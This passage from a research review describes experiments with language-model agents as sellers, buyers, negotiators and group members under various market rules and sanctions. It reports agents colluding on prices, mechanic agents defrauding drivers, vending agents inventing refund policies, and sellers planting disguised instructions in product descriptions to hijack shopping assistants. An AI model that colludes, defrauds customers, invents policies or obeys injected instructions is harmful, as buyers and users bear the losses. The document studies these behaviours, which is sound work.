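The researchers set the thresholds to keep false alarms rare but do not report how often they occurred. The enforcer acted in 81 of the 90 governed runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Some firms may have been sanctioned wrongly. Researchers could check this by running the enforcer on programs that each produce the competitive quantity and counting the sanctions. False alarms matter because specialising is often efficient. A bakery and a butcher's shop on the same street divide the market completely, and making each sell half the bread and half the meat would help nobody.

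Enforcement would also be harder outside the simulation. The detector uses data on how much each firm makes of each good, which a marketplace could have for sales on its own site but not for sales elsewhere. In the simulation, the two firms also can't leave, merge or come back under new names. Suspending one of only two firms also harms buyers, because the remaining firm would earn the most by charging 72.50 for its cheaper good and 77.50 for the other, well above the competitive price of 63.30. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues leave markets with three or more firms, and firms that can talk to each other, to future work.

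### Are written prohibitions useless?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that written prohibitions do not reliably bind agents under pressure to optimise. Keppo and colleagues, however, found that a prohibition worked on GPT-5-mini, a model both studies tested. Two patient copies of the model set prices 57% above the competitive level, but when the prompt told them to avoid collusion, they set prices 29% below it. Each condition had only five runs, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

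The results may conflict because the tasks differed, with one experiment measuring prices and the other measuring market division. A model that obeys a ban on restricting output might make more of its cheaper good, which would lower the price but raise its collusion tier. Testing both kinds of instruction in both markets, and measuring prices each time, would help to settle this.

Garra compared a warning with a penalty. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, his models' prices averaged 0.57 under the prompt that encouraged high prices. Telling the models that someone was monitoring the market reduced the average to 0.24. A deduction from profits that grew with the size and duration of the overcharge reduced it to 0.08, although the models were shown only their reduced profits, not the rule. Adding a third seller, whose random prices centred on the old competitive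 price, pushed the other sellers' prices below the new competitive level.

Each condition had only seven runs, so the ranking is tentative. The penalty also used the exact competitive price, which a real regulator would have to estimate. But it targets the price buyers pay, so a firm that specialises without overcharging would owe nothing. In this respect, price is a better target than market division.

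The strongest reason to prefer enforced rules over prohibitions in prompts is that each seller writes its own agent's prompt. Keppo and colleagues point out that a firm may have no incentive to include a prohibition, and that outsiders may be unable to check whether it has. A marketplace can penalise overcharging without seeing any prompt.

### When a platform and its sellers exploit the same agent

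*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) describes how a platform and its sellers can each profit at buyers' expense by exploiting any predictable biases in a shopping agent. The platform decides the order in which the agent sees products, and the sellers write the descriptions. The two sides don't need to communicate or know why their tactics work. Nor do they need the restraint that sellers need to keep prices high, when each must resist undercutting the others.

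In Affonso's simulation, six sellers offer products of different quality at fixed prices. The best is worth 0.90 and costs 0.49, so a buyer gains 0.41. The worst is worth 0.20 and costs 0.32, so a buyer loses 0.12. The platform and the sellers are Q-learning programs. The platform chooses how much weight to give quality and sellers' bids when ranking products, and it earns money only from the winning seller's bid. The sellers choose their bids and how aggressively to optimise their descriptions.

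The shopping agent is a formula with biases based on measurements of real language models. It scores the best product only 0.054 higher than the worst for quality and price, but adds 1.30 to the score of whichever product comes first. If the worst product is first and the best is fifth, and they don't differ in any other way, the agent picks the worst about 3.5 times as often as the best.

When the platform ranked by quality and sellers didn't manipulate their descriptions, consumer surplus averaged 0.303. It fell by 27.0% when only the platform learned, rose by 9.6% when only the sellers learned, and fell by 37.1% when both learned. The fall when both learned was more than twice the 17.4% predicted by adding the separate effects.

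Affonso attributes the sellers' positive effect to better sellers earning higher margins, which let them spend more on their descriptions. But the model's payoffs include no cost for manipulation. A more likely reason is that the agent responds more strongly to descriptions near the top of the list, where a ranking by quality puts the best products.

The platform's ranking therefore matters most. In a further test with fixed rankings, sellers' learning still helped buyers when bids counted for two thirds of the ranking and quality for one third, but it reduced consumer surplus by 69% when only bids counted. This sudden change may be partly an artefact of the model. Sellers have only three possible bids, so many will bid the same amount, and even a small weight on quality can then decide their order.

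The model probably exaggerates the platform's incentive to mislead, because it assumes that shoppers can't leave and that the platform earns nothing from repeat visits. Affonso calls the pattern "vertical tacit collusion", but it involves no punishment and neither side has to hold back for the other's sake. It is therefore harder to break up by turning the parties against each other, and competition law aimed at coordination may not catch it.

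Changing the agent itself is more promising. When Affonso replaced it with one that judged only quality and price, the extra harm from joint learning fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7. The agent's bias towards certain positions in a list on its own caused a loss of 29.4%. An agent's provider could reduce this bias by having the agent read each list in several random orders. Asking people to check the agent's choices was less effective. Shoppers who overrode half of its recommendations still lost 15.1%.

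## Simulated marketplaces with agents as buyers and sellers

Affonso's shopping agent was a formula, so it had only the biases he gave it. Other researchers have simulated markets in which language models act as buyers and sellers, deciding what to ask, whom to believe and when to pay. Researchers can use these simulations to measure whether buyers get what they want, but they must first define what that is.

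### Microsoft's restaurant market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market simulator from Microsoft. Each customer has an assistant agent and each business has a service agent. The assistant searches a catalogue, messages businesses about prices and amenities, receives proposals that list items and prices, and pays for the one it accepts. At the start, the assistant doesn't know which businesses can meet the request, and the businesses don't know the customer's budget. A program generated the customers and businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

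A customer's gain from a purchase is

U = V × F − P

P is the price. F is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. V is what a complete match is worth to the customer, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. Consumer welfare is the sum of U over all completed purchases.

Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs 11 on average, at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music, so V is 22. If her agent orders it for 10 at a restaurant with both, she gains 12. If it orders the dish for 9 at a restaurant without music, she loses 9, because the measure then gives the meal a value of zero. The measure also leaves out the restaurants, so a price cut from 11 to 10 raises consumer welfare by 1 even though the restaurant loses the same amount.

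Bansal and colleagues compared two kinds of search. In the realistic version, the assistant wrote its own queries and got pages of ten businesses that matched on menu items. In the perfect version, it got the three best matches. The researchers also calculated three baselines without agents, all of which chose among businesses with the right items. The first picked at random, the second picked the cheapest, and the third picked at random from those that also had the right amenities. The optimum was the cheapest business that met every requirement.

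| Model | Realistic search | Perfect search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Beat the first two baselines | Close to the optimum, beat all three baselines |
| GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | Beat the first two baselines | Better than with realistic search |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Well below its result with perfect search, but above GPT-4o for restaurants | Above GPT-4o for restaurants |
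| Qwen3-4B | Well below its result with perfect search | Close to GPT-4o for contractors |
| Qwen3-14B | Poor | Poor |

Qwen3-14B sometimes stopped before paying or bought far too much. The better models chose well once they had good candidates, so most of their remaining loss came from search.

Longer lists of search results reduced consumer welfare. When the first search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A shopper who searched as economic theory recommends could ignore the extra options. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash messaged all of them, but this did not improve its results.

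### The first offer usually wins

Bansal and colleagues suspect that long lists do harm partly because agents accept early offers. When three identical businesses appeared in a list, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. Only Qwen3-4B had a strong bias, towards the third. The order in which proposals arrived mattered far more, with every model choosing the first 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose it in some tests. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, but when GPT-4.1 chose among contractors, it picked the first proposal only 4.5 times as often as the third (60% against 13.3%).

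These percentages don't measure harm to buyers. If three offers are equally good, taking the first saves time and does the customer no harm. The customer is worse off when a better offer arrives a moment later, and other customers are too if businesses respond by spending money on faster replies instead of better food. Reading a list in several random orders might help an agent like Affonso's, but it wouldn't help here because the agent never sees the later offers. A marketplace could instead hold all proposals until a deadline and deliver them together.

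Some businesses in the simulation also tried to mislead the assistants with descriptions that contained false credentials, made-up claims of popularity, scare stories about competitors, or text disguised as instructions to the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most attempts, although the strongest false instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable, and false instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business.

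### When the seller knows what the buyer needs

Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer relies on the seller to determine what is needed as well as to provide it. For example, a driver who hears a strange noise in the engine relies on the mechanic to diagnose the problem and fix it. Credence goods also include much of medicine, law and financial advice.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1 play a standard experiment on these markets. The setup is like a garage market in which four mechanics compete for four drivers. Each driver's car is equally likely to have a big fault or a small one, and only the mechanic can tell which. A full repair costs the mechanic 6 and fixes either fault, while a minor repair costs 2 and fixes only the small one. A working car is worth 10 to the driver, and a driver who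 stays away keeps 1.6. Mechanics post a price for each repair, and a driver who chooses a mechanic must accept the recommendation and pay.

A mechanic can cheat by doing a minor repair on a big fault (under-treatment), doing a full repair on a small fault (over-treatment), or charging for a full repair after doing a minor one (overcharging). The researchers compared three sets of rules. Standard theory predicts the following for selfish, fully rational players.

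| Rule | Fraud it prevents | Predicted price of minor and full repair | Total income per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Any, 3 | 12 |
| Verifiability: the driver can see which repair was done | Overcharging | 3, 7 | 24 |
| Liability: the mechanic must fix the fault | Under-treatment | Any, 5 | 24 |

Verifiability works in theory because drivers can compare profit margins. If a minor repair is priced at 3 and a full repair at 7, the mechanic earns 1 on either and has no reason to lie about the fault. If the minor repair is priced at 4 instead, the mechanic earns 2 on a minor repair and 1 on a full repair, so a driver should expect a minor repair whatever the fault.

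The agents did not reason this way. In single-round markets with verifiability, mechanics told to maximise their own payoff charged on average 5 for a minor repair and 9 for a major one, which gave them equal margins. An honest mechanic at those prices would leave a driver with 3 on average, but no drivers came. Mechanics with no stated objective charged 4 and 7. A driver who expected only minor repairs at those prices would get 1 on average, less than by staying away, yet every driver came. Drivers' preference for low prices explains both results. Staying away did protect drivers from the selfish mechanics, who intended to cheat even when it earned them nothing.

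Without any rule, drivers entered single-round markets only when mechanics were told to maximise the combined payoff. With liability, every driver entered, but mechanics given no objective charged 8 for either repair, so drivers gained 2 instead of the predicted 5. Liability is also the hardest rule to enforce in practice, because a customer often can't prove that an expert cheated or was negligent.

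### Sixteen rounds, and a comparison with people

When the same eight agents met for 16 rounds, prices fell and most drivers came in, but the fraud continued. Erlei and Meub compared these markets with a 2011 experiment in which people played almost the same game. In some markets, drivers could recognise mechanics they had used before, which is labelled "reputation" in the table. The first four rows describe markets with neither verifiability nor reputation. The agent columns differ in the goal the mechanics were given.

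| | People | Agents: no objective | Agents: own payoff | Agents: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who bought a repair | 73% | 77% | 67% | 100% |
| Drivers per active mechanic | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Average price paid | 5.4 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Overcharging | 79% | 62% | 99% | 4% |
| Under-treatment, no rule | 73% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Under-treatment, reputation | 64% | 87% | 100% | 5% |
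| Under-treatment, verifiability | 53% | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| Under-treatment, both | 36% | 99% | 100% | 2% |

Verifiability and reputation together halved under-treatment among people, but among agents the results depended almost entirely on the mechanics' instructions. Verifiability could improve little because low prices already attracted drivers, and drivers ignored the margins that would have revealed a mechanic's intentions. Reputation had little effect because drivers rarely used it to punish mechanics and went back to cheap ones who had cheated them. In markets with selfish mechanics and reputation, the four drivers earned a total of 55 over 16 rounds, compared with the 102 they would have earned by staying at home.

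Some of the more puzzling results may be artefacts. Erlei and Meub report that reputation cut total income from about 15 a round to 9.75 when mechanics were selfish, but raised it when they had no objective. The selfish mechanics did the minor repair in almost every case, with or without reputation. If half of the faults are big, total income in such a market can't average more than 12 a round. The average of 15 without reputation suggests that those runs happened to contain fewer big faults, which would make the market without reputation look better than it was. The paper's efficiency scores for people and agents also have different baselines, since human mechanics received 1.6 in any round without a customer and the agents received nothing.

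The simulation's design may also partly explain the market concentration. All four drivers were copies of one model given the same prices, so they would tend to pick the same mechanic. Drivers with agents from several companies might spread their business across more mechanics.

One result is relevant to whether designers should rely on rules or on motives. In the market without rules, mechanics told to maximise the combined payoff lost money, and fair mechanics only broke even. With verifiability, fair mechanics earned 0.85 a round and selfish ones 0.54, so an owner might have a commercial reason to choose a fair agent. But every mechanic in a market had the same instruction, so the experiment doesn't show whether a fair mechanic would survive against selfish competitors.

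### Fifteen thousand negotiations

In the first two simulations, buyers mostly chose among posted prices or proposals, while the third tested haggling. *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (Newsroom America, December 2026) reported that Yale researchers had found which of five leading models bargains best, but it did not name any of the models. Its source is very probably *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), which has the same numbers of models and negotiations and mostly Yale authors.

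Each buyer had a secret maximum price and each seller a secret minimum. The seller posted a price, then the two agents exchanged offers and messages for up to ten rounds. Every model played both roles against every model, including itself, over the same 600 listings. In 400 of these, some price would benefit both sides. In the other 200, the buyer's maximum was below the seller's minimum, so the right result was no deal.

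If the seller's minimum is 60 and the buyer's maximum is 100, they have 40 to divide. At a price of 85, the seller gets 25 of it, or 62.5%. The score below multiplies a model's average share by the proportion of worthwhile deals it closed.

| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
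| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

OpenAI's o3 did best as both seller and buyer. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. In each round it then gave up, on average, 55% of the remaining distance to its minimum. With a minimum of 100, it might open at 304 and drop to 192 in one step. This let it charge stubborn and compliant buyers different prices and still close 95.6% of the worthwhile deals. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than any other model. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, and had the smallest share and the fewest deals.

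Bergemann and colleagues compared only five models and did not assign these strategies at random, so their results can't prove that the high opening price caused the win. Their prompt also advised agents to open aggressively and concede gradually, and o3 may simply have followed that advice best. By contrast, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) found in *Advancing AI Negotiations* that warmth helped. They ran a competition at MIT with over 180,000 negotiations between agents whose prompts the entrants had written. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, reports that many entrants had wrongly expected a ruthless agent to do best. The two findings are compatible if the best agent asks for a lot at first and then concedes pleasantly.

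Better bargaining mostly moves money from one side to the other. Total welfare falls only when a worthwhile deal fails or a harmful one goes through. When o3 bought from GPT-4.1 in cases with no worthwhile deal, the GPT-4.1 seller accepted less than its minimum 11.5% of the time. Giving everyone the best agent wouldn't divide the gains equally. Buyers got 48.5% of the gain when DeepSeek-V3 played itself, but 32.3% when o3 played itself. The rule that the seller names the first price favours sellers more when both agents are skilled at using it.

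A buyer's loss from using a weaker agent looks smaller as a share of the price than as a share of the possible gain from bargaining. Stanford HAI's *the art of the automated negotiation* describes an experiment in which buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more. If an item is priced at 1,000 and there is 100 to bargain over, that 2% is 20, or a fifth of the possible gain. In another case, a user hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and the agent agreed to pay $900.

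### What stands in for a person's values

| | Magentic Marketplace | Credence goods | Yale negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Up to 100 customers and 300 businesses | Four buyers and four experts | One buyer and one seller |
| Stand-in for the buyer's values | Twice the average price, if every request is met | 10 for a solved problem, 1.6 for staying away | A maximum price |
| Main measure | Customers' total gain | Both sides' income, and fraud | Share of the gain and deals closed |
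| What the researchers varied | Search, number of results, sellers' tactics | Rules, reputation, experts' instructions | The model in each role |

Only the credence-goods experiment compared legal rules that a government might impose. Magentic Marketplace is better suited to studying how a platform should arrange search and offers, and the Yale design isolates how much one agent's skill harms the other side.

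The invented values matter most for the size of an effect. If the customer who asked for live music would have been nearly as happy without it, and valued that meal at 20, the purchase that counted as a loss of 9 would become a gain of 11, and an agent that picked the cheapest restaurant would look sensible. The falls of 44% and 65.4% in consumer welfare might shrink considerably under such preferences. But an agent that pays $900 against a budget of $500 has failed under almost any assumption about what its user values.

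These measures also leave out how people feel about the procedure. In the credence-goods market, drivers gain 2 on average when selfish mechanics charge 3 and always cheat them, but only 1 when honest mechanics charge 9. Measured by income alone, the drivers are better off being cheated. If the service were medical treatment, few people would accept a cheap market in which every serious illness went untreated. Erlei and Meub themselves doubt that people would tolerate widespread fraud in return for low prices.

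The simulated customers gave complete requests and exact limits, whereas people leave things out, change their minds and sometimes learn what they want by looking. Markets with real participants are needed to measure what people fail to convey to their agents.

### Whether newer models change the findings

All three simulations used models released in 2025 or earlier. Stronger models have since appeared, but they still differ in bargaining skill. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where 18 models run simulated online businesses, Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of the available bargaining range when buying from suppliers and Kimi K2.6 kept 60%. The choice of model mattered about four times as much as the type of supplier. *PieArena* (2026), which uses business-school cases, found that frontier agents negotiate at the level of MBA students, so a person who bargains without an agent may also be at a disadvantage.

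Models other than GPT-5.1 also sell dishonestly. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek v3.2, each ran a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The researchers told them to maximise profit and neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct. Agents refused refunds by calling defects normal and invented company policies to avoid returns. They also had to pay for the computation they used, and some stopped weighing refund requests carefully and dismissed most of them. A buyer's agent that judges sellers by price alone would do poorly in such a market.

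A newer model's resistance to manipulation is weak evidence that it will wait for other offers before accepting one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every attempt at manipulation in Magentic Marketplace, but in some tests it accepted the first proposal every time.

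## Simulated groups and organisations under different rules

In the simulated marketplaces, changing the model or its instructions often altered the result as much as changing the rule. To isolate a rule's effect, researchers have to change the rule while keeping the agents and their goals the same. *CoopEval* does this for four mechanisms. It tested six language models in four social dilemmas, both without a mechanism and with each of the four, and recorded more than 50,000 decisions.

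### Four ways to sustain cooperation

In the simplest dilemma, which also appears in the discussion of contracts, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets nothing. In another, three players each decide whether to put a token into a pot, which grows by half before they split it equally, so a token worth 1 returns only 0.50 to the player who contributed it. The other two are a trust game, in which an investor relies on a partner to share the returns, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and whoever names the lower one takes a bonus from the other.

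Under repetition, the same agents keep playing, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Suppose each agent cooperates until its partner defects, then defects for good. In the simplest dilemma, an agent that defects gains 1 at once and loses 1 in every later round. On average, four more rounds follow, so the agent loses more than it gains.

Under the reputation rule, partners change every round, but each agent can see what its new partner did recently and can refuse to cooperate with a known cheat. One version shows only the partner's own record. A fuller version also shows the records of the partner's earlier partners, and of those agents' partners.

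Under mediation, agents may hand their decision to a program whose plan everyone can read. Suppose the program cooperates if both agents delegate and defects if only one does. If its partner delegates, an agent gets a payoff of 2 by delegating and at most 1 by playing for itself. If its partner doesn't delegate, the program defects on the agent's behalf, which is the best reply. So an agent never does worse by delegating than by playing for itself.

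A contract sets payments for particular actions, as in the earlier example where a defector pays 1.5 to a partner who cooperates. For both mediation and contracts, each agent proposes a design, the agents vote for every proposal they approve of, and they then play under the winning proposal.

The researchers prove that all four mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium if histories are long enough and another round is likely enough. But universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't predict which outcome the models will reach. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates.

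| | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

### Why contracts and mediation did best

A group often needs only one good proposal to cooperate. In most games, at least one proposed contract or mediator won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. Once such a contract is in force, an agent only has to compare a few numbers to choose its move. Mediation scored lower than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and the small Qwen model often failed to delegate to the winning mediator.

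An agent has more to work out under reputation, because it has to read a history, guess what it predicts and decide how to respond. Tewolde, one of the benchmark's lead authors, suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that this difference in "strategic legibility" may explain the ranking. Under reputation, 58% of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about other players. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, so a bad record did hurt an agent. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet, which weakened the reward for building a good reputation.

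The comparison also favours contracts and mediation because their voting stage let agents settle on a plan, whereas agents under reputation had no way to agree on how to treat a cheat. Tewolde accepts that other versions could produce a different ranking. A fair test would let agents under reputation vote on a norm for interpreting records.

Scores under contracts averaged 0.80 but varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. An agent can score above 1 by collecting payments or exploiting a cooperative partner. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

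### What selection rewards

The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which owners gradually switch to the models that earn most against the current mix. Without a mechanism, owners dropped GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated at all often, and scores fell. Scores rose when there was a mechanism, as owners dropped models that defected or failed to delegate.

In the simplest dilemma, played for an average of five rounds, two agents that cooperate until betrayed earn 10 each. When one of them meets a constant defector, the defector earns 7 and the cooperator earns 4. Two defectors earn 5 each. If a share q of agents cooperate until betrayed and the rest always defect, the cooperators earn 4 + 6q on average and the defectors earn 5 + 2q. Once q is above a quarter, the cooperators earn more and owners copy them. The prosocial agents in the earlier calculation lost out because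 they never stopped cooperating with defectors.

When cooperators make up less than a quarter of the population, selection favours the defectors. *CoopEval* started with equal shares of its six models, so its results don't show whether cooperation would spread in a population made up mostly of defectors. Selection also favours whatever raises the agents' payoffs in the game. If the players are competing sellers, selection could spread the ability to keep prices high.

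### Shared resources and sanctions

Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, the shared-resource simulation mentioned earlier, in 2024. Suppose five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month. If the lake starts full, each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If each takes 15, only 25 tons remain, which grow to 50, and the same catch would then empty the lake.

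Contracts did worse in the later version of GovSim that Huang and colleagues used. In *CoopEval*, the prompt lists every action and payoff, so drafting a good contract takes little work. In GovSim, agents have to calculate how much the lake's fish population will grow, and an error in the contract binds everyone.

Groups can also let members punish one another. As *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) recounts, Fehr and Gächter showed in 2000 that this sustains cooperation among people, and Gürerk and colleagues found in 2006 that people voluntarily move to groups that allow sanctions. But punishment creates its own dilemma, because each member would rather leave it to the others. Suppose four members have 20 tokens each, and every token in the common pot returns 0.40 to each of them. A member who keeps all 20 ends up 12 tokens better off than if he had contributed them.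 If the other three each spend 2 tokens to take 6 from him, he loses 18, which is more than he gained. But if one of the three saves those 2 tokens, the free-rider loses only 12, which just cancels his gain.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language model agents choose each round between a group with sanctions and one without, then decide how much of their 20 tokens each to contribute. Members of the group with sanctions received extra tokens to reward or punish one another. The study found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to free-ride.

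Reasoning may not be the main cause of defection. Without a mechanism, the newer models in *CoopEval* nearly always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. The prompts told them to maximise their own points, which defecting does in a one-off dilemma. The result shows that the models understood the game and followed instructions, but it gives little reason to think they would free-ride when an owner asked for something else.

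*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares agents directly with people. When costly punishment became available, people's contributions in the final round rose by about twelve tokens, while the agents' contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. Agents punished in one round were no more likely to punish in the next, whereas people often retaliate. The study tested four names for the same sanction and attributes the fall in contributions to the cost of punishing rather than the wording.

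Penalties did change agents' behaviour in the price competition experiments, where software applied them automatically and no agent had to pay to punish another. A designer who wants agents to face sanctions should probably have an enforcer apply them instead of relying on the agents to punish one another.

The enforcer also has to be able to recognise a breach. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, simulated a group whose members report private information and some may report whatever suits them. Auditing 10% of reports raised the accuracy of the group's decisions from 26.5% to 53.5%. When audits couldn't tell false reports from true ones, sanctions had no effect, whatever their size. But these simulated members followed fixed formulas. When Han replaced them with Llama and Mistral language models, the models reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so the experiment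 couldn't test whether audits deter language models from misreporting.

### Five ways to run one market

A rule can affect the outcome even when nobody cheats. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) compared five trading rules while keeping values, costs and general instructions the same. Four buyers valued a single item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best result is three trades, with gains of 70, 45 and 5, or 120 in total.

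In a call market, everyone submits a sealed price and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. In a posted-offer market, sellers name prices and each buyer accepts one or passes. A posted-bid market reverses the roles. In a continuous double auction, agents arrive one at a time and either accept a standing offer or make their own. In bilateral bargaining, buyers and sellers meet in random pairs, and a pair trades if the buyer's single bid is at least as high as the seller's single asking price. The table shows what percentage of the possible 120 the agents achieved.

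| | Average | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5 | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
| Posted offers | 66.5 | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
| Posted bids | 66.2 | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4 | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

The rule also determined who gained more. Buyers got 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted prices, but only 14.3% when buyers did, because whoever named the price tended to be too generous. An owner who wants buyers to do well might therefore let sellers set prices, but buyers could lose this advantage if sellers' agents learn to ask for more. In the negotiations that Bergemann and colleagues ran, where the seller named the first price and the two sides then haggled, sellers usually got the larger share.

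Part of the loss in bilateral bargaining comes from the random pairing. A buyer with a value of 50 may meet the cheapest seller, which leaves the buyer who values the item at 100 with a more expensive one. Even if every pair with something to gain made a deal, the market would on average achieve only about 84% of the possible 120. Gemini's 81% is close to the best that any negotiator could do under this rule, while a better negotiator could score well above Claude's 33.2%.

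No trading rule was best for every model. Claude did better in the double auction than in the call market, while Gemini's score fell from 100% in the call market to 35.2% in the double auction. A platform that tested its rules on only one model could choose a rule that works badly for customers who use another.

### When a better model does as well as a better rule

In the main experiment by Han, a group of agents had to find the right answer among twelve using sixteen clue cards, each of which ruled something out. Each agent saw a few cards and recorded their contents. Under the group's rules, a program checked these records against the cards and put the valid ones in a table for a final agent to read. When three agents held two cards each, the group was right 26% of the time. When four agents held four different cards each, so that the table covered all sixteen, the group was always right.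 Small Llama models working under these rules beat Llama models almost nine times their size by 58 percentage points. The larger models drew on the same set of cards and made the same number of calls, but had no shared table.

Checking records mattered as much as sharing them. When some records were invalid, the group that checked them was always right, while models that reasoned over the unchecked pool were always wrong. In another test, several reports repeated the same mistake. Voting and debate preserved the mistake, because five reports that copy one error look like five independent confirmations. Small models that checked each record beat the larger models by 68 points.

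Better models could make some of these rules unnecessary. Han tested three newer models on tasks where the context contained all the information they needed, such as working out which of several dated records was current or which expert to trust. The rules still helped DeepSeek V3.2 a great deal and Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat, but they added nothing for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which sorted the information without them. The ranking of the models is uncertain because each test had only ten runs. It is plausible, though, that a strong model doesn't need a rule to organise information it already has, but still can't work out a clue that nobody passed on.

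Better models may also not remove the need for rules that change incentives. An agent that perfectly understands a social dilemma still gains by defecting, and the strongest models in *CoopEval* defected until a mechanism made it in their interest to cooperate.

Han built each task around the fault that his rule repairs, so the size of his effects is weak evidence about ordinary teams. One of his later tests helps to show which part of a rule improves accuracy. Auditing a quarter of reports raised it from 46.7% to 80%, while rearranging the accepted reports into a neater summary had no detectable effect.

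### One sentence about who bears the loss

Organisations also have rules for what happens after a failure, such as whose budget to cut or which agent to shut down. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) varied only the rule for failure. Three agents start with 12 units of resources between them and have three rounds to contribute enough to a common fund. Under four of the five rules, one agent is eliminated after each round in which the fund falls short: a random agent, the one the agents vote out, the poorest or the richest. Under the fifth, all three are eliminated if the fund is still short at the end.

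Suppose the agents hold 1, 5 and 6, the fund needs 10, and the poorest agent is eliminated if the fund falls short. Giving is risky under this rule. If the agent with 6 gives everything and the others give nothing, the fund is still short and that agent, now the poorest, is eliminated. If nobody gives anything, the agent with 1 is eliminated, and the other two can still pay the 10 later. Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models, across 228 combinations of resources and targets. The table shows the average percentage of agents eliminated for four of the models.

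| Who is eliminated | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at the end | 41 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| A random agent | 16 | 40 | 13 | 21 |
| An agent chosen by vote | 18 | 76 | 13 | 47 |
| The poorest | 48 | 71 | 16 | 46 |
| The richest | 9 | 37 | 29 | 58 |

For every model, the gap between the safest and the least safe rule was at least 22 percentage points. Chen concludes that there is "no safe default". That is true across all seven models, but making everyone share the loss at the end was safest for six of the seven, and five of them lost practically no agents under it. Under that rule, no agent can gain from another's elimination. Gemini 3 Pro is a serious exception because the whole group suffers when shared punishment fails.

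The wording of a rule can also do harm. In single-round games, GPT-5.1 agents let the poorest agent be eliminated 81% of the time when the rule said that the poorest would be eliminated. When Chen deleted that sentence but kept the consequences the same, the elimination rate fell to 22%, and payments into the fund rose from 29% of the target to 129%. Over three rounds, however, the agents saw who disappeared and worked out the rule, and the elimination rate was 65%. A designer would do better to change who bears the loss than to hide who bears it.

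### A single agent and a simulated firm

In all these games, each agent had its own payoff, whereas agents inside a firm share a goal but have different jobs. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared one copy of a model with a team of copies on the same twelve tasks. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they mainly tested.

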